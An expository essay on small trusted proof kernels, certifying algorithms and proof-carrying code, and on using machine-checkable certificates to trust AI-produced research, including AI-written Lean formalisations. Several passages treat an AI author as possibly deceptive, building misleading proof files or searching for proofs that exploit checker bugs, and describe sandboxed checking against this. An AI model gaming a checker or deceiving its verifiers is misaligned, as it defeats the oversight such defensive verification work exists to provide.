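# Small trusted proof checkers as a model for trusting AI research

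## What a proof checker does and how little of it must be trusted

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking, step by step, that each proof follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic. Widely used ones include Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them when a proof is too long or intricate for human referees. Engineers use them on software. Because a program is written in a precisely defined language, engineers can try to prove statements about it, such as "this program never returns a wrong answer".

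A proof assistant is a large program, and large programs have bugs. To make its results trustworthy, its designers confine the job of deciding whether a proof is correct to a small part of the program, the kernel. The rest can be experimental or even buggy, because nothing counts as proved until the kernel has checked it.

### From a statement to a theorem

Work in Lean starts with a statement, such as "there are infinitely many primes". The user writes definitions for the words in it or takes them from a library. Lean's main library is Mathlib, a human-reviewed collection that de Moura, Lean's original designer, put at over 2.2 million lines in slides from 2026. Lean also has three standard axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. Another concerns quotients, which treat related objects as the same. The last is a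 form of the axiom of choice.

Hardly anyone writes out a proof in full. Instead, the user types tactics, short commands that each run a program to search for the next steps, for example by simplifying an expression, splitting into cases, or trying every lemma that fits. Together the tactics build a proof term, the complete low-level record of the proof. The kernel checks this term and never receives the tactic script. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, ammkrn adds that a tactic can be arbitrarily complicated without adding to the code the user must trust.

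The arrangement works because a program can always determine whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, even though no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists.

### Automath and the de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built his work on that difference. He designed Automath, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check, around 1967, according to the *aut 4.1 manual*, the handbook of a later Automath checker. Automath did not search for proofs, so its users had to supply every step. In the early 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated a whole textbook into it, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, and the computer checked all of it. De Bruijn recalled in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* that the length of the translation and the checking time grew only in proportion to the length of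 the original, and that memory was a problem but speed never was.

In the same essay, de Bruijn compared a program that finds proofs to an automated professor, who may choose the topics, and a program that checks them to an automated student, who must work through whatever is assigned. He also pictured mathematics as an assembly line. A genius supplies vague ideas, people with less and less mathematical training fill in the details, and a checker goes over the result. Because checking takes endurance and very little talent, de Bruijn assigned it to a machine.

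The de Bruijn criterion comes from Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*. A proof assistant satisfies this criterion if it allows "independent checking by a small program." Barendregt and Wiedijk observed that a formal proof may run to several megabytes, but the program that checks it can be small because it only has to check that each step follows one of a few logical rules. A mathematician can read such a program, and anyone who still doubts the result can run a different checker, one they trust, on the same proof. The assistant must therefore provide the proof itself, in a form that makes sense outside the assistant.

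### The LCF architecture

In 1972, Robin Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than a megabyte. Proofs filled the memory, so Milner designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, to keep theorems and discard their proofs. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes the logician Michael Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer at a small blackboard rubbing out the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

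To stop the rest of the program from declaring a theorem without proving it, Milner used an abstract data type, a kind of value whose internals the programming language hides from all code outside one module. The module for the type "theorem" provides the axioms as ready-made values and the inference rules as functions. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Outside code can call these functions in any order, but the language's type checker rejects any attempt to produce a theorem another way. Isabelle and the HOL family of provers descend from this design.

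Paulson, who created Isabelle, maintains that Milner's design does not satisfy the de Bruijn criterion but competes with it. He concedes that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, since an LCF system produces no certificate that could be checked elsewhere. In its favour, he argues that LCF saves memory by not storing proofs. He says this still matters on his 32-gigabyte machine because proofs have grown as fast as computers, and he notes that Coq users have many tricks for keeping their stored proofs small.

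Barendregt and Wiedijk describe the Poincaré Principle, their name for the rule that an equation needs no written proof if an algorithm can verify it. The checker computes both sides instead. This makes proofs much shorter, and it means the checker must include code to do the computation. They admit that this is in tension with the requirement that the checker be a simple program, but think it justifiable because the basic steps of computation are themselves simple.

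The de Bruijn approach has a clear advantage for proofs from untrusted sources. The recipient can check the proof term on another machine with another program, while the LCF guarantee holds only inside the running system and depends on the programming language, which is why Paulson requires a strongly typed one. Python shows what can go wrong without one. In *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text that builds a 234-line checker in Python, Naskrecki points out that a Python object can redefine equality so that it counts as equal to anything. Naskrecki's checker uses proof terms, but it still has to check the exact class of every piece of the term.

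### One proof, rule by rule

In Lean's logic, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, the term "fun a, fun b, a" proves "A implies (B implies A)" for any propositions A and B. It takes a proof a of A, written a : A, and then a proof b of B, and returns a. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) sets out Lean's typing rules by name, and checking this term takes two of them.

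| Step | Assumptions so far | Claim to check | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (fun a, fun b, a) : A implies (B implies A) | t-lam |
| 2 | a : A | (fun b, a) : B implies A | t-lam |
| 3 | a : A, b : B | a : A | t-bvar |

The rule t-lam covers functions. To check that a function proves "A implies X", the checker adds the function's argument to the assumptions as a proof of A, then checks that the body proves X. (The rule also requires A to be a proper type, which it is because it is a proposition.) Step 1 applies t-lam to the outer function and step 2 applies it to the inner one. This leaves a single variable, which the checker looks up in the list of assumptions using t-bvar. The entry is a : A, which matches the claim, so the check succeeds.

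The same argument works outside Lean. In the system of logic that Gerhard Gentzen published in 1934, it consists of two uses of the introduction rule for implication and one use of the start rule, which lets one conclude anything already assumed. An actual kernel works in a slightly different order. It first computes what the term proves, then compares the result with the statement. Another rule, t-defeq, covers that comparison by letting one type replace another when the two are equal by definition or by computation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are.

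Suppose that a tactic has a bug, picks the wrong variable and produces "fun a, fun b, b". Steps 1 and 2 go through as before. At step 3 the kernel needs a proof of A, but the list of assumptions gives b : B. The rule t-defeq does not apply, since A and B are unrelated propositions and no computation turns one into the other. The kernel rejects the term and the user sees an error. The bug wastes some time, but no false theorem enters the library.

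De Moura's slides include an attempt to prove that 3 is odd using 2 as the witness. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, so setting k = 2 leaves the claim that 3 = 5, which no term proves.

The rejected term is a valid proof of a different statement, "A implies (B implies B)". If the faulty tactic had been able to change the statement to match, the kernel would have accepted the proof.

### How large real kernels are

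Logic textbooks fit the rules on a page, but working kernels are longer. Wiedijk counted the lines in five of them in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, a project proposal, though his figures are well over a decade old. For Lean, Dvořák (2025) asked in a forum thread, *Trusted codebase size*, how many lines one really has to trust, and the mathematician Floris van Doorn tentatively estimated about 20,000.

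| Checker | Lines of code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Naskrecki's teaching checker | 234 | Naskrecki |
| HOL Light | 700 | Wiedijk |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | Wiedijk |
| HOL4 | 6,000 | Wiedijk |
| ProofPower | 7,000 | Wiedijk |
| Coq (now Rocq) | 14,000 | Wiedijk |
| Independent checkers for Lean | 6,000 to 8,000 | van Doorn, in Dvořák's thread |
| Lean 4 | about 20,000 | van Doorn, in Dvořák's thread |

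Wiedijk also cites rough error rates of about two bugs per thousand lines in production software and about 0.1 in NASA's space mission software. At the NASA rate, one would expect 0.07 bugs in HOL Light's kernel, 1.4 in Coq's and two in Lean's. Few kernel bugs would let a false proof through, and kernels get unusual scrutiny, so these numbers are useful only for comparing kernel sizes. By this estimate, the expected number of errors varies nearly thirtyfold among kernels called "small".

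Lean is at the bottom of the table even though, according to Carneiro, its designers wanted a leaner kernel than Coq's, whose many interacting features had led to periodic reports of unsoundness. But van Doorn's understanding is that nobody set out to make Lean's kernel as small as possible, and that the line between the kernel and the rest of the program is not entirely sharp. The kernel grew mainly for speed. In the pure logic, the number 3 is "the successor of the successor of the successor of zero", and a number in the millions would be a chain of millions of symbols. When the developers rewrote Lean as Lean 4, they gave the kernel direct arithmetic on large numbers and built-in support for more elaborate data types. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. The manual still describes the kernel as minimal, which is fair in the sense that it only checks proof terms.

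A checker's length matters less if several people write checkers independently. Lean can export a proof to a plain file, which a program that shares no code with Lean can then check. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, listed 36 checkers and variants, 13 of them in Rust and one each in COBOL and TeX. De Bruijn had wanted something similar, and saw little point in using a system to verify itself. He wrote that if we doubt someone's story, that person's assurance that it is true should not help, and we should prefer to hear it from someone else.

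### What else lies in the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be correct, including the kernel and the logic it implements. Carneiro had earlier proved that Lean's logic is consistent, provided that standard set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets are added. That proof does not directly cover Lean 4, whose logic has changed, although later work by Sebastian Ullrich deals with some of the changes. Wiedijk explains that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof assistant cannot prove its own consistency and can at most establish that its code implements its logic correctly.

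Trusting a proof checker also means trusting the operating system and hardware it runs on. De Bruijn saw no way to guarantee these absolutely, but thought computers superior in every respect to humans doing the same mechanical checking. Independent checkers add their own compilers to what must be trusted, though a user who runs several need only trust that not all the checkers are faulty. For software, ammkrn distinguishes a proof about a Lean program, which depends on the kernel, from the claim that the compiled program behaves as proved, which also depends on the compiler.

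Paulson worries most that the definitions or the theorem may be wrong, because then the proof means nothing. He finds the danger modest in mathematics, where textbooks fix most definitions, and serious when someone formalises a real-world problem. He complains particularly about computer security, where authors have often set up the model to favour the result they wanted. His remedy, which differs from de Bruijn's and Milner's, is to write proofs that a person can read, with the intermediate claims visible, since a wrong definition tends to show up when the steps don't go as expected.

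A careless author and a dishonest one call for different precautions. A correct checker will refuse a proof of a falsehood, ammkrn warns, but it will not protect a reader from a file that passes its checks and was built to mislead. Such a file might redefine a notion buried so deep that no referee looks at it, or use look-alike characters to hide a change. The Lean developers recommend a stricter procedure against this. The person who wants the result writes the statement in a trusted environment. A tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the term, which Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both then check outside the sandbox. The developers reserve this procedure for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI".

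Proof checking can already handle an author who might be an AI system trying to deceive. Lecture notes from a course at MIT (2026) present humans, tactics and AI as interchangeable, untrusted sources of proof terms. The drawback has been the labour of formalising proofs. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a full working week, about ten times the effort of writing the page well in the ordinary way. An AI system could take over that labour.

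AI researchers, though, mostly produce programs, benchmark scores, and claims that one training method works better than another, rather than theorems. Some of these results might come with another kind of certificate, data that lets a simple program confirm them without repeating the work. For others, it is hard even to say what the formal statement would be. Could people accept the results of research done by AI the way they accept a proof checked by Lean, with no trust in the researcher and a little in the checker?

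## The theoretical case for checking results instead of trusting the researcher

Users of ordinary software faced this question long before AI systems did research, because they too receive answers they cannot judge. In 1993 a researcher sent a graph, a set of points joined by lines, to Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who ran a library of algorithms called LEDA. LEDA's program had reported that nobody could draw the graph on paper without lines crossing, but the researcher enclosed a drawing with no crossings. The program's algorithm had a well-known proof of correctness, but the code had a bug, which Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find.

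### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) concludes that a program should supply evidence with each answer, in a form its user can easily check, and calls such a program a certifying algorithm. Given an input x, the program returns an answer y and a certificate w that y is right for x. A second, much shorter program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects the answer.

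LEDA's repaired program gives evidence whether or not a graph can be drawn without crossings. If it can, the program lists the order of the lines around each point. The checker traces and counts the regions that these orders imply. For a connected graph with n points and m lines, the orders describe a drawing without crossings exactly when the number of regions f satisfies Euler's formula, n + f = m + 2.

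If no such drawing exists, the program picks out a part of the graph with one of two forbidden shapes. One is five points, each joined to all the others, with ten lines in total. By Euler's formula, a flat drawing of it would have seven regions. But each region has at least three lines on its border and each line borders at most two regions, so ten lines can border at most six regions. Proving that every graph with no flat drawing contains one of the two shapes is much harder, but the user never needs that theorem.

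The LEDA program has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. For another LEDA program, which pairs off as many points of a graph as possible, the figures are 280 and 26. A checker establishes only that one answer to one input is right, but the user doesn't need to care how the program produced it. McConnell and colleagues point out that even if someone has tampered with the program, an answer that passes the check is still correct.

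### Two certificates worked by hand

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B by the textbook method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it speeds up the multiplication of large matrices. Below, a12 is the entry in row 1, column 2 of A, and C is the product.

| Seven products | Entries of C |
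|---|---|
| m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22) | c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7 |
| m2 = (a21 + a22) b11 | c12 = m3 + m5 |
| m3 = a11 (b12 − b22) | c21 = m2 + m4 |
| m4 = a22 (b21 − b11) | c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6 |
| m5 = (a11 + a12) b22 | |
| m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12) | |
| m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22) | |

There are 16 ways to multiply an entry of A by an entry of B, and C has four entries. The scheme is correct if each of the 16 terms has the right coefficient in each entry of C, which gives 64 equations in whole numbers. The coefficient must be 1 in eight of them and 0 in the other 56. Each coefficient is the sum of seven numbers, one for each product in the scheme. Each number is the coefficient of the A entry in that product, times the coefficient of the B entry in it, times the coefficient of the product in the chosen entry of C.

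For example, c12 should equal a11b12 + a12b22. The algorithm computes it as m3 + m5, where m3 = a11b12 − a11b22 and m5 = a11b22 + a12b22. The a11b22 terms cancel, leaving the two required terms, and the other 13 possible terms never appear. This verifies 16 of the 64 equations, and the other three entries can be checked the same way. If a search program had proposed (a11 − a12) b22 for m5, the coefficient of a12b22 would have been −1 and the check would have failed.

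The whole certificate is 84 small integers, twelve for each product. The check is the same whether Strassen, a random search or an AI system wrote them down. Six multiplications are too few, but the equations do not show this, because proving it requires ruling out every possible scheme with six.

A claim that no better solution exists needs a different kind of certificate. Suppose a workshop makes x units of one product and y of another, earning 2 and 3 per unit. Each unit of either product takes 1 hour of labour, and the products use 1 and 3 kilos of steel per unit. With 4 hours of labour and 6 kilos of steel, the workshop must maximize 2x + 3y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, and x, y ≥ 0. A solver returns x = 3, y = 1, which uses all the labour and steel and earns 9. The certificate must show that no other plan earns more.

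The solver also supplies two multipliers, 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the labour constraint by 1.5 gives 1.5x + 1.5y ≤ 6. Multiplying the steel constraint by 0.5 gives 0.5x + 1.5y ≤ 3. The sum is 2x + 3y ≤ 9, so no plan earns more than 9.

In general, the problem is to maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, and the certificate is a list of non-negative multipliers y with yᵀA ≥ cᵀ. Then cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb for every allowed x, so a plan whose value equals yᵀb is the best possible. A solver that wrongly reported x = 4, y = 0 as the best plan, earning 8, could not produce a valid certificate. The checker would reject the multipliers 2 and 0 because they give a bound of 8 on 2x + 2y, which is not the quantity being maximized.

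Strong duality, the theorem that matching multipliers exist whenever both problems have solutions, is the difficult part, and again the user does not need it. Real solvers work with rounded numbers, so their values rarely match exactly. To fix this, McConnell and colleagues describe using the solver only to identify which constraints determine the solution, then recomputing both solutions in exact fractions.

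### Programs that arrive with a proof

Operating systems sometimes run a stranger's code in their most privileged part, where one bad memory access can compromise the machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee proposed that the operating system publish a safety policy and that the supplier attach to the machine code a formal proof that the code obeys it. The system checks the proof before it runs the code. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes the scheme for host systems generally. The scheme uses no cryptography and relies on no outside authority. A digital signature would establish who sent the code, which helps only if the recipient trusts the sender.

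The first versions still required a good deal of trust. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) reports that Necula's later checker had about 26,000 lines of trusted code, 23,000 of them in a component that reads the machine code and works out what needs proving. Other researchers showed that one of the typing rules in SpecialJ, a proof-carrying system for Java, was unsound. SpecialJ treated its typing rules as axioms, so nothing else in the system would have caught the error.

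In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) set out to build the smallest checker that could do a practical task. Their checker verifies proofs that a program for the Sparc processor never executes an illegal instruction or accesses memory outside an allowed range.

| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| Proof checker, in C | 803 |
| Logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
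| How Sparc instructions are encoded | 460 |
| What Sparc instructions do | 1,005 |
| Definition of "safe" | 105 |
| Total | 2,668 |

Appel and colleagues cite a finding that early web browsers that could run Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines of code. At that rate, one would expect about nine bugs in 26,000 lines and about one bug in 2,668 lines.

About 70 per cent of the trusted lines are definitions, not checking code. They belong in the trusted base because the theorem mentions them. If the definition of the "load" instruction is wrong, the checker will still verify the theorem correctly, but the theorem will not describe the real processor. The supplier's own lemmas and internal definitions do not add to the trusted lines, and neither do Lean's tactics.

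Because the trusted base was small, the proofs in this prototype could be 1,000 times as large as the programs. Wu and colleagues shrank them by letting the supplier first send general rules, each with a proof of its soundness, and then a short certificate that uses those rules. This added 366 lines of trusted code.

### The argument and its four premises

Suppose a researcher, human or machine, announces a claim and hands over a formal statement S with a certificate w. A checker accepts them. The claim then follows from four premises:

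1. The checker is sound, so it accepts a certificate only for a true statement.
2. S is the intended statement: if S holds, so does the claim.
3. The assumptions about the world on which S rests are true.
4. Somebody ran this checker on this S and this w, and it accepted.

If the claim is false, at least one premise is false. The argument is attractive because none of the premises is about the researcher's honesty or skill. But a researcher who also writes S, picks the assumptions or reports the outcome of the check is part of the trusted base again.

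Keeping a checker small helps make it sound, as does using several independently written checkers. A checker can also be slightly unsound by design, with a known error rate. McConnell and colleagues describe a 1977 test for a claimed matrix product AB = C, in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. The checker picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, which is far less work than computing AB. If C is wrong, each random vector exposes the error with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that twenty vectors all miss it is less than one in a million. The checker must choose the vectors after C is fixed, or a dishonest supplier could tailor the error to them.

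In *Automation and Validation*, Cook thinks people are much more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by an error in the proof assistant. He argues that a wrong result would pass only if its faulty proof exploited an unknown bug. This is convincing for honest mistakes, because two rare events would have to coincide. The argument is weaker for an AI system that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts, because that process selects for proofs that exploit a bug.

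A checker has to verify the statement its users intended. If a checker for a sorting program confirms only that each item in the output is no smaller than the one before, it will accept an empty list or a list of a thousand zeros, whatever the input was. It has to confirm as well that the output contains the same items as the input, and McConnell and colleagues warn about this trap. Writing a checker can also expose a vague specification. An early LEDA program relied on the unstated assumption that every point in the graph had at least one line, and its developers noticed this only when they designed the check.

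A certificate can pass every check and still fail in practice if its assumptions about the world are wrong. In the workshop example, suppose the supplier delivers 5 kilos of steel instead of 6. Every line of the certificate still checks, but the workshop cannot carry out the plan. Cook found the same fault in collision-avoidance software while doing work for Amazon's drone programme. The software's formal guarantee assumed that two aircraft flew at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. Formal guarantees about software also assume that the hardware works correctly. One version of the Pentium chip made division errors because a lookup table was incomplete, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

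The premise that the check was run and passed is the easiest for a recipient to confirm, because they can repeat a check that takes little computation. McConnell and colleagues suggest that a phone could verify an answer from a fast but untrusted server. The recipient must keep a private copy of the input, because a program with access to it could change the input to fit its answer. The premise is hard to confirm when the check needs a lot of computation or private data, because the recipient then has only somebody's word that it passed.

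### What certificates cannot do

A claim can be true even if the checker rejects its certificate. In the workshop problem, the multipliers 1 and 1 give 2x + 4y ≤ 10, which is a valid bound but doesn't show that 9 is the best possible, even though it is. Likewise, if an AI system searches for a proof for a month and finds none, the statement may be false, true but hard to prove, or true but unprovable from the axioms.

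Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with computable rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. This limit comes from the proof system, so it applies to Lean whatever the universe is like, because Lean's proofs are finite texts built by fixed rules. Miranda (2026), however, suggests in *Asking the Right Question* that the limit may not matter if physical reality is continuous, and that nobody can find out whether it is. Some theories of continuous quantities do escape the limit, such as the elementary algebra of real numbers, but they are too weak for most of mathematics.

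A more practical obstacle is that certificates can be too long. A delivery round of under 500 kilometres is itself a short certificate that such a round exists. But nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short and proves that no such round exists, and most computer scientists doubt there is one. McConnell and colleagues show that if every certificate has to be short and quick to check, the only yes-or-no problems that qualify are those with short evidence for both answers (the class NP ∩ coNP). They don't impose that limit, because people have certified the best solutions to many individual cases of harder problems.

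"Certifying Algorithms" (McConnell et al., 2011) proves that every deterministic program has a certifying version that is about as fast, provided someone has a formal proof that the program is correct. The certificate consists of the program's text, that proof, and a record of the run. The construction isn't meant to be practical, but it shows that certifying answers is never harder in principle than proving the program correct.

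Experimental claims are harder to check this way. A checker can confirm that an average was computed correctly from a table of results, but not that the table records what happened or that the next experiment will come out the same way. Checking those claims requires a formal model that links the numbers to the world, and the conclusion then depends on assuming that the model is correct.

### From checked proofs to checked AI

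Miranda, a computer scientist at Stanford, wants people to oversee AI this way. His essay starts from a colleague's worry that language models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so researchers skim it and trust it. He answers that in mathematics nobody has to read it all. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long, but the statement fits on one line. If the proof is in Lean, a person only has to check that the formal statement matches the informal one. Miranda concedes that this check takes real understanding, and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

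How much work a proof checker saves depends on the claim. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers. The safety theorem of Appel and colleagues looks almost as short, but a reader must read 1,865 lines of definitions to understand it. Miranda argues that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be put into formal language. Even if he is right, a formal definition of a relationship would take more work to check than any proof about the relationship, and there would be no agreed standard to check the definition against.

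*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the design to what AI systems do, not only to what they claim. In its proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least gives a sound bound on the probability that it fails to. The AI system can remain a black box. For an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, the specification would require both versions to behave alike and the new one to lack certain security holes. The world model would cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

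Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would give if it worked. World models run from level 0 (none) through black-box simulators and causal models audited by human experts to models verified against the laws of physics. At level 5 no model is needed, because the specification holds in every possible world, as Strassen's 64 equations do. Specifications run from 0 to 7, where 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context. Verifiers run from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing and automated attacks at the lower levels. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, which requires at least a known limit on how much a finite run leaves unexamined.

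Andrew Dickson objects that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody can specify the physical world well enough for a proof to guarantee much about it. His example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal tools to rule out design errors in a computer that guided the landing, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

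Dickson objects most strongly to an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a DNA synthesis machine guaranteed not to make anything harmful. He reasons that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the body over years. In 2022, the state of the art was simulating a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state. A buyer also could not easily tell whether the physical machine matched the one in the proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds reckons that the biology alone would take "a thousand years of progress".

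Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. Their first answer is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly as the plan gets longer. With ε at one in a thousand, it falls to about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000.

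Proponents also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is incomplete because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. The model inside a capable AI also may not be one that people can read and audit.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and with a formal model those beliefs are at least written down where others can dispute them. This one seems right, but it is only a reason to do the modelling, not to expect strong guarantees from it.

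Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's core authors, answers Dickson differently. He argues that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify instead of verifying existing ones. He wants to start with infrastructure: software without security holes, sound cryptography, and hardware that limits what an AI can run. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise count DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens as one of the easier early goals. Proving this requires only a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulated body. The proof covers only that list, so a harmful sequence that nobody thought to include gets through. The difficulty is now in choosing the statement to prove rather than in the assumptions about the world, and people can at least inspect that statement and add to it.

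Software has the same divide. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server would require a formal description of every server it might contact.

Dickson accepts that formal methods give real guarantees about programs, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Their objections therefore apply much less to an AI researcher who submits a proof or an algorithm than to one who submits a drug. A trained neural network falls in between, because it is a program that nobody wrote to a specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated method took a network that had learned to add, extracted its algorithm as Python code, and proved in the verification language Dafny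 that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Addition has an exact definition to prove the code against, but Dalrymple and colleagues write that for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, a robust definition would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on facts far outside the conversation.

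## AI-written mathematics checked by machine

Mathematics has the exact definitions that "harmful advice" lacks, and mathematicians have used proof checkers on a larger scale than almost anyone else. Until recently, the obstacle was the labour of writing proofs in a form a machine could check. The usual yardstick is the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales, who proved the conjecture and worked on the formal proof, estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and runs to about 500,000 lines. Formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups, took 15 people six years, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a Chinese newspaper report.

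Hales considers autoformalization, in which AI translates informal mathematics into a proof assistant's language, to have been practical since 2026. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with an AI system that still needed human help whenever it got stuck. In March 2026 the company announced a formal proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions. The proof had about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000.

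### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project, funded until 2029, to formalise it in Lean. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that its model Claude wrote in 11 days.

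Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a formalization with 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines, some 2.5 million of them generated boilerplate. Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel and wrote about six billion tokens (word fragments), according to Anthropic. The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Their mathematical guidance consisted of remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

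The first attempts failed after some early success, when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the lab behind Prove2Me, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

Suppose an agent has to prove a theorem T and sees that T would follow from two simpler statements, A and B. It posts A and B on the platform and writes a Lean proof of T that assumes them. Lean checks this proof using only the statements of A and B. Other agents then split A and B further until they reach statements that follow from Mathlib alone. Once every statement T depends on has been proved, the platform marks T as proved.

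An agent with limited memory can work on such a tree because it needs only the statements near its own task. The platform also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes Lean faster, and gives each statement a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse it. Anthropic credits these changes for the success, but the comparison with the earlier failed attempts is loose, since about 7 per cent of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines came from them.

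A sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false intermediate statement, but trying to prove one can waste days of work, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. These reviews could be wrong. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after cancelling a multiplication by r from both sides of an equation between maps. That step is invalid for the same reason as on a clock, where doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6. Another agent objected, and the first found its mistake about an hour and a half before the whole proof was complete.

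Checking the pieces separately leaves room for a circular argument. If one agent proved A from B and another proved B from A, each proof would pass on its own, but neither statement would be proved. One of the agents therefore told the team that the theorem was only "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled every piece the next morning, and a day later built the whole tree as a single Lean project that would fail if the theorem rested on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator, an outside tool, then confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, also accepted the proof.

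### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the indivisible building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are for whole numbers. The proof that the list of them is complete covers roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. On 26 October 2026, Axiom announced a complete Lean version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines.

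The agents started from Axiom's blueprint, a map of the proof based on the literature. It had 108 milestones, which the system broke into about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The finished code has 2.05 million declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems), according to the project's page, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

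A group at Tsinghua University was also working towards the theorem with its own AI system. Between January and August 2026 it formalised four of the major results needed, in 994,000 lines, and one of its members said that the full classification was still a very long way off. Axiom announced the full classification less than eight weeks after that report appeared. Adding agents does not speed up the work in proportion, because some statements depend on others. The Tsinghua group's network of 30,298 statements contained a chain of 458 in which each depended on the one before, and working in parallel made the system only 4.2 times as fast, as 韩 reports.

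Translating the published proof exposed mistakes in it. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing hypotheses, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A 1986 proof included the claim that a certain collection of groups was closed under an operation, but the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample, 虎嗅网 reports. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that closes the gap, and the classification still holds.

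This is good evidence for the method, because the argument had stood in the literature for forty years. The agents could not pass over a plausible claim, as a human reader of a long paper can, because the kernel would accept nothing built on it until they had proved it.

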